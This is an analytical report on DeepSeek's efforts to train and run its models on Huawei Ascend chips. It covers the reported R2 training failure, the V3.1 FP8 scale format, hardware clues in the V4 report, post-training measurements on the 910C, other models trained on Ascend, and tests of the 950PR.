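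The order for 160,000 chips is very large for Huawei. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) relays an estimate from Bloomberg's sources that a shortage of advanced memory would limit 950DT production in 2026 to the low hundreds of thousands. If that means 300,000, DeepSeek wants more than half of that year's output of a chip that Huawei must also supply to other customers. Delivery could take over a year. Huawei had reportedly allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, a tenth of the order.

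DeepSeek reportedly asked Chinese officials to press Huawei to deliver faster. In early 2025, according to the FT, the officials had been urging a reluctant DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. Neither company confirmed the plan for the cluster.

The 160,000 chips would take up only part of a site designed for about a gigawatt of power, and Bloomberg's sources did not say what would fill the rest. The US official had also said the alleged Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia. Since DeepSeek was still building the new site in September, those chips would have had to be in a finished section or in another building.

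DeepSeek and Huawei then worked more closely together. For the Ascend software that DeepSeek published on 30 September, Huawei contributed a SuperPOD design and a network layout that the two companies had defined jointly, and opened up the chips' low-level instructions so that DeepSeek's TileLang could use them. In October, news outlets reported that the companies were also designing a chip together.

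On 3 November STAR Market Daily, citing several people in the supply chain, reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend. A day later Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware and that the partnership might extend to full model training in 2027.

Within two months, the reports went from no plan to train on the 950DT to a plan to pre-train the next flagship on the 950 series. DeepSeek may have changed its plan, perhaps because the September software made training on Ascend look feasible. Both reports could also be true without a change of plan, because Bloomberg's sources were talking about one order for one site, and DeepSeek could train V5 on other Ascend chips elsewhere. That seems less likely, because the 950DT is the version Huawei built for training, and DeepSeek was struggling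 to get enough of them even for inference. The supply-chain sources may also have been too optimistic. People who sell parts for Ascend systems benefit from such a story, and they may know what DeepSeek has ordered without knowing how it will use it.

Even DeepSeek's reported allotment of 16,000 Ascend 950s would be enough for a serious attempt at training a model. At peak FP8 speed, those chips have about four times the throughput of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. But DeepSeek would have to stop using them to serve paying customers for weeks, and it was already charging more at busy hours.

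### Two readings of the R2 episode

Supporters of export controls can point to R2 as evidence that the controls work. DeepSeek could not buy the Nvidia chips it wanted, tried the best Chinese substitute, failed and lost months to its rivals. More than a year later, Channel Insider still described DeepSeek as dependent on Nvidia for training. If the smuggling story is true, DeepSeek wanted Blackwell chips enough to have servers taken apart abroad and carried into China in pieces.

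This argument is weakest on who forced the switch. According to the FT's three sources, Chinese authorities did, starting after R1's release in January, when DeepSeek could still buy H20s legally. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) places the pressure after Washington's April ban on the H20, which would make the American rules more directly responsible. That version is hard to believe, because it would have given DeepSeek about six weeks to move to a new platform and train a flagship model before the end of May. Still, both policies contributed to the months lost on R2, because American rules had already made good training chips scarce and Beijing then pushed DeepSeek towards an alternative that was not ready.

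The failure can also be read as an early stumble that taught both companies what to fix. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the FT that Huawei was going through "growing pains" and that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time". The schedule supports his view, since DeepSeek had only a little over four months between R1's release and the end of May to move its training software to Ascend and complete a run, and V3's final run alone had taken nearly two months. Nvidia's platform also had a long head start, and the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China said in January 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek extensive help in training V3.

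Later events also fit, up to a point. DeepSeek and Huawei have since built Ascend versions of the software that a large training run needs, and Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. But the R2 failure may have contributed little to this. Chips take years to design, so Huawei must have settled much of the 950 series, including its FP8 support and faster links, before DeepSeek's attempt failed. Scarce Nvidia chips and pressure from Beijing would have pushed the companies to improve the software anyway.

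Better software also can't produce more chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, argued in 2026 that Huawei's roadmap would not close the performance gap with Nvidia, and that Chinese memory production would not grow enough to close the gap in volume. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. If Meituan can do that, DeepSeek can probably complete a training run on Ascend by 2027, and its harder problem will be getting enough chips to train a model that competes with the best American ones.

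## What technical documents and measurements show

### V3.1's number format

DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times reported that it had failed to train R2 on Ascend. DeepSeek wrote in the announcement that V3.1 used a "UE8M0 FP8 Scale", and pinned a comment below it. According to Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), the comment described UE8M0 FP8 as a format for the next generation of Chinese chips, which were "about to be released".

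UE8M0 is a format for the scale factors used when a model's numbers are stored in FP8. In E4M3, the FP8 variant that DeepSeek uses, one bit holds the sign, four the exponent and three the fraction, and the largest possible number is 448. A model's values don't fit neatly into this range, so software groups them into blocks, divides every value in a block by a shared scale factor and stores the results in FP8. To recover a value, the chip multiplies the stored number by the scale. DeepSeek had stored V3's scales as ordinary 32-bit numbers. UE8M0 stores each scale in one byte, with no sign or fraction. A byte with the value E stands for 2^(E−127), so every scale is a power of two.

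Suppose the largest value in a block is 3.7. The scale that maps it exactly onto 448 is 3.7 ÷ 448, or 0.00826. UE8M0 can represent only powers of two, so the software rounds the scale up to 2^−6, or 0.015625, and writes the byte 121. The next lower power, 2^−7, would turn 3.7 into 473.6, which is too large for FP8. Dividing 3.7 by the rounded scale gives 236.8. FP8 has only multiples of 16 in this range, so the chip stores 240, which reads back as 3.75, an error of 1.4%. The ideal scale would have preserved 3.7 exactly, but other values in the block would still have had errors of up to about 6%, because FP8 has only three fraction bits. The chip can apply the coarser power-of-two scale by adjusting exponents, which takes little circuitry and normally adds no rounding error.

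The UE8M0 format hardly shrinks the model. DeepSeek uses FP8 blocks of 128 by 128 values for weights, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each block takes 16,388 bytes with a four-byte scale factor and 16,385 with UE8M0's one-byte scale factor. Across V3.1's 685 billion parameters, the change saves about 125 megabytes out of 685 gigabytes, or 0.02%. Yet Cao's *DeepSeek’s V3.1 model emerges as ‘key pillar’ for China’s chip self-sufficiency* relays a claim that UE8M0 cuts memory use by up to 75%, and Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* gives the same figure for memory bandwidth. The scale factor itself shrinks by 75%. A model also shrinks by 75% when it goes from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek had already made most of that saving with V3.

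Investors took the comment as good news for Chinese chips. Shares in the chip designers Cambricon and Hygon rose by the daily limit, and those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 14%, according to Geopolitechs. Trivium China thought, with good reason, that markets had misunderstood the comment. The format comes from a 2023 specification that Nvidia helped write for the Open Compute Project, an industry body. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it in hardware, and the spelling "UE8M0" is Nvidia's. DeepSeek also didn't name a chipmaker. Geopolitechs cites a Phoenix News report that nearly all the leading Chinese chipmakers were in talks with DeepSeek.

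The comment also doesn't show where DeepSeek trained V3.1, because software can apply power-of-two scales on older Nvidia chips too. DeepSeek had used such scales for some of V3's intermediate results on H800s. At most, the comment is evidence that DeepSeek wanted its models to run well on the coming Chinese chips and knew which formats those chips would handle.

Native FP8 support matters for Ascend because DeepSeek had trained V3 largely in FP8. The 910C lacks it, so to train on that chip DeepSeek would have had to switch to 16-bit arithmetic, which doubles the memory traffic for the same values, and recheck the numerical behaviour of its training code. Peak throughput would also have been 800 TFLOPS per chip, against the H800's 1,979 at FP8. The lack of FP8 support may have contributed to the failure of R2, although no source has said so. The 950 series removes this obstacle, since Huawei's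 roadmap lists both FP8 and the shared-scale formats for it.

### The V4 technical report

DeepSeek's V4 report, published in April 2026, names Ascend in describing a faster way to run the model's experts. The method splits the experts into small groups, so that chips can compute with one group while the tokens for the next are still being sent. DeepSeek says it validated the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The speedup was 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times where quick responses matter most.

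DeepSeek does not give separate speedups for the two kinds of chip, and at the time it released only the Nvidia version of the code. The second figure includes "rollouts", the answers that a model generates for practice during reinforcement learning. Rollouts are part of post-training, but generating them is inference, because the chips compute no gradients. Ascend chips could therefore have helped post-train V4 without computing gradients, the harder part of training. That would fit Huawei's claim that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training.

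DeepSeek does not name the hardware that trained V4 anywhere in the report or its appendix. For V3 it had given both the chip and the number. The wording still gives some clues:

- DeepSeek refers to "our GPU cluster" in its account of post-training, but calls Ascend chips NPUs.
- It explains how it made the backward pass of attention reproducible by giving each "SM" its own buffer. An SM, or streaming multiprocessor, is a unit of an Nvidia GPU, and only training has a backward pass.
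- It checks new kernels against versions written by hand for CUDA.
- In post-training it reused its "existing FP8 training framework" without modification, which rules out the 910C for that work unless DeepSeek had a separate 16-bit version.

These clues make it very likely that DeepSeek developed V4's training code for Nvidia chips, and likely that it pre-trained the model on them. They don't show which generation of Nvidia chip DeepSeek used, so they neither support nor weaken the allegation about smuggled Blackwells.

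The report also contains a rule for deciding whether a chip's links are fast enough. If h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d is the internal width of an expert, sending one token through one expert takes 6hd operations. It also moves 3h bytes: h bytes on the way there, in FP8, and 2h on the way back, in 16-bit numbers. Chips can hide the communication behind the computation if

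peak operations per second ÷ link bandwidth in bytes per second ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

In V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. The Ascend 910C, with 800 TFLOPS and 784 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, comes to about 1,020. Counting the links in only one direction doubles this to 2,040, and sending 16-bit numbers both ways lowers the limit to 4,608, but the chip is still well below it. In the cluster that trained V3, each H800 had only about 50 gigabytes per second for traffic between machines, which gives almost 40,000 operations per byte, far above the limit. By this measure, a Huawei SuperPOD suits mixture-of-experts models better than DeepSeek's old Nvidia cluster did. This is partly because a slower chip needs less bandwidth to stay under the limit. The rule also covers only expert traffic.

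DeepSeek also advises chipmakers to aim for this balance instead of adding bandwidth without limit, and to leave enough power for chips to compute and communicate at the same time. It may now be giving Huawei such advice directly. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people who said DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of future Ascend chips.

### Post-training V4 on the Ascend 910C

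The most detailed public measurements of a DeepSeek model training on Ascend come from *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026), a report by engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on post-training both sizes of V4 on 910C chips. It apparently describes the project in the Shenzhen government's June announcement, which James reported. The team taught the models operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes.

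With the public training recipe, V4-Pro reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of only 11.67%. The chips spent 52.2% of their working time on communication. Expert traffic made up just 14.5% of that communication, as expected from DeepSeek's rule. Combining partial results and gradients accounted for 48.4%, and passing data between groups of chips that held successive layers accounted for 36.7%.

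Limited memory caused much of this traffic. Each processor had 64 gigabytes, so the recipe split each layer's calculations across several processors, typically four, which had to combine their partial results. The team reduced the split to two processors for attention and kept each expert on a single processor. It also moved the optimiser's data to the host computers' memory and fetched it in pieces while the chips were working.

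V4's unusual design caused a second problem. Its sparse attention selects scattered pieces of earlier text, and the backward pass of this operation took 16.9% of all computing time, more than any other operation. The arithmetic units were mostly idle while the chip collected data from memory. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, many of which only moved or converted numbers. The engineers merged many of these small kernels and built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to tune others. The agent made one normalisation kernel almost twelve times faster, but sped up the backward pass of sparse attention by only a fifth to a quarter.

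Together these changes raised the MFU to 34.22%, almost three times the starting point. That is a good result compared with V3's training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 33% of its H800s' 16-bit peak. However, DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in FP8, where the peak is twice as high.

If the 910C could sustain 34% at scale, it would be fast enough for DeepSeek to use for pre-training. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. On 10,000 of the two-processor 910C packages, that would take about 41 days at 34%, or 120 days at the original 11.67%. Both estimates exclude time lost to breakdowns, restarts and failed attempts.

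The team's evidence on reliability is much weaker. Its stability test used the smaller V4-Flash on 128 processors and ran for 800 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number. Each processor has half the memory of a full 910C, so the 128 probably amount to 64 full 910Cs. The table compares the test with DeepSeek's pre-training of the same model.

| | Stability test on Ascend | DeepSeek's pre-training of V4-Flash |
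|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | about 1 million | up to 75.5 million |
| Steps | 800 | at least 424,000 |
| Total tokens | at most 0.84 billion | 32 trillion |
| Longest text sequence | 8,192 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Pre-training used about 38,000 times as many tokens as the test. At an MFU of 34%, the whole test would take 64 packages about an hour, or less than half a day at a tenth of that efficiency. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a group of 64 has a failure about every four weeks. The test would probably have finished without a failure on any working hardware, so it provides almost no evidence of how Ascend handles failures.

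The post-training results show that the chips computed useful gradients. After the full post-training, V4-Flash's average score on four operations-research benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 71.8%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. A serious numerical fault would probably have damaged the model, but a small bias that builds up over hundreds of thousands of steps could have gone unnoticed.

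Pre-training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges", with sudden jumps in the model's error. Restoring an earlier copy of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek eventually controlled the jumps by limiting extreme values inside the experts and, when a jump occurred, by temporarily choosing experts with an older version of the weights. It also wrote kernels that give identical results every time, so engineers could replay a problem to look for its cause. This is even more useful on a new chip, where an unexplained jump might come from the model, the software or the hardware.

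### Pangu and other models pre-trained on Ascend

Huawei has published much longer training runs of its own. In April 2025 it described Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, at an MFU above 50%. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so its chips don't have to send tokens to experts on other chips. A month later Huawei described Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters that is close to DeepSeek's V3 in size and design. Huawei reported an MFU of 30% for this model on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9% before it tuned the system.

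Huawei published these results the same spring that DeepSeek was reportedly failing to train R2. Both can be true, because Huawei designed Pangu around its own chips and could send any fault to the people who had built the hardware or written the software, while DeepSeek had at most a few months to move a training system tuned for Nvidia's chips and FP8. The Pangu runs make it unlikely that R2 failed because Ascend is fundamentally unable to pre-train large models. It is more likely that DeepSeek was short of time, software or experience.

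In July 2025 anonymous researchers alleged that Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model in the Pangu family, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it. The dispute makes the Pangu record harder to interpret, because a model that starts from another model's weights needs less training of its own.

Other Chinese organisations have since trained models on Ascend. In December 2025, China Telecom's AI institute described TeleChat3-MoE, a family of models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters that it had trained entirely on Ascend. Zhipu AI trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, on Ascend servers, but built part of it from an existing 9-billion-parameter language model. TeleChat3-MoE is the better precedent for DeepSeek because its models are large language models similar in design to DeepSeek's.

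None of these models has matched DeepSeek's best. Shan and Patel point out that Huawei, even with Pangu, has no leading AI developer of its own to show what its chips can do. A weaker model can come from poorer data or research as easily as from poorer chips, so the gap doesn't measure how good the chips are. But developers still have no example of a leading model trained on Ascend.

### Tests of the Ascend 950PR and a forecast

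Li wrote in November that DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on the newer 950 series. In October, Shan and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis had published tests of an Ascend 950PR. Their unit had 28 cores for matrix arithmetic, 56 for other operations and 128 gigabytes of memory. They measured how long each core took to fetch data from different addresses and used the pattern to work out how Huawei had divided the chip. The cores fell into two groups, which matched the two pieces of silicon inside the package.

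They also found that the 950PR and 950DT come in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the full specification. Some variants may be only for testing. Huawei sorts both processors and memory by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, whereas Nvidia sorts only the processors. Buyers running inference can give the weaker chips less work. In training, the slowest chip holds up the rest, so DeepSeek would need thousands of nearly identical chips or have to balance the load carefully. The peak figures in Huawei's roadmap may therefore overstate what an average 950 delivers.

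Shan and Patel nevertheless consider Huawei's software mature. They forecast that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's stack by 2027 or 2028, citing the work DeepSeek's engineers have already put into Ascend and pressure from inside and outside the company to build a fully Chinese system.

The forecast is plausible, but it doesn't separate training from inference, where DeepSeek has made more visible progress. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) lists the parts of DeepSeek's December release as operators, communication, memory management, the inference pipeline and task scheduling. A company with as many users as DeepSeek could do most of its computing on Ascend by 2027 and still pre-train its largest models on Nvidia chips.
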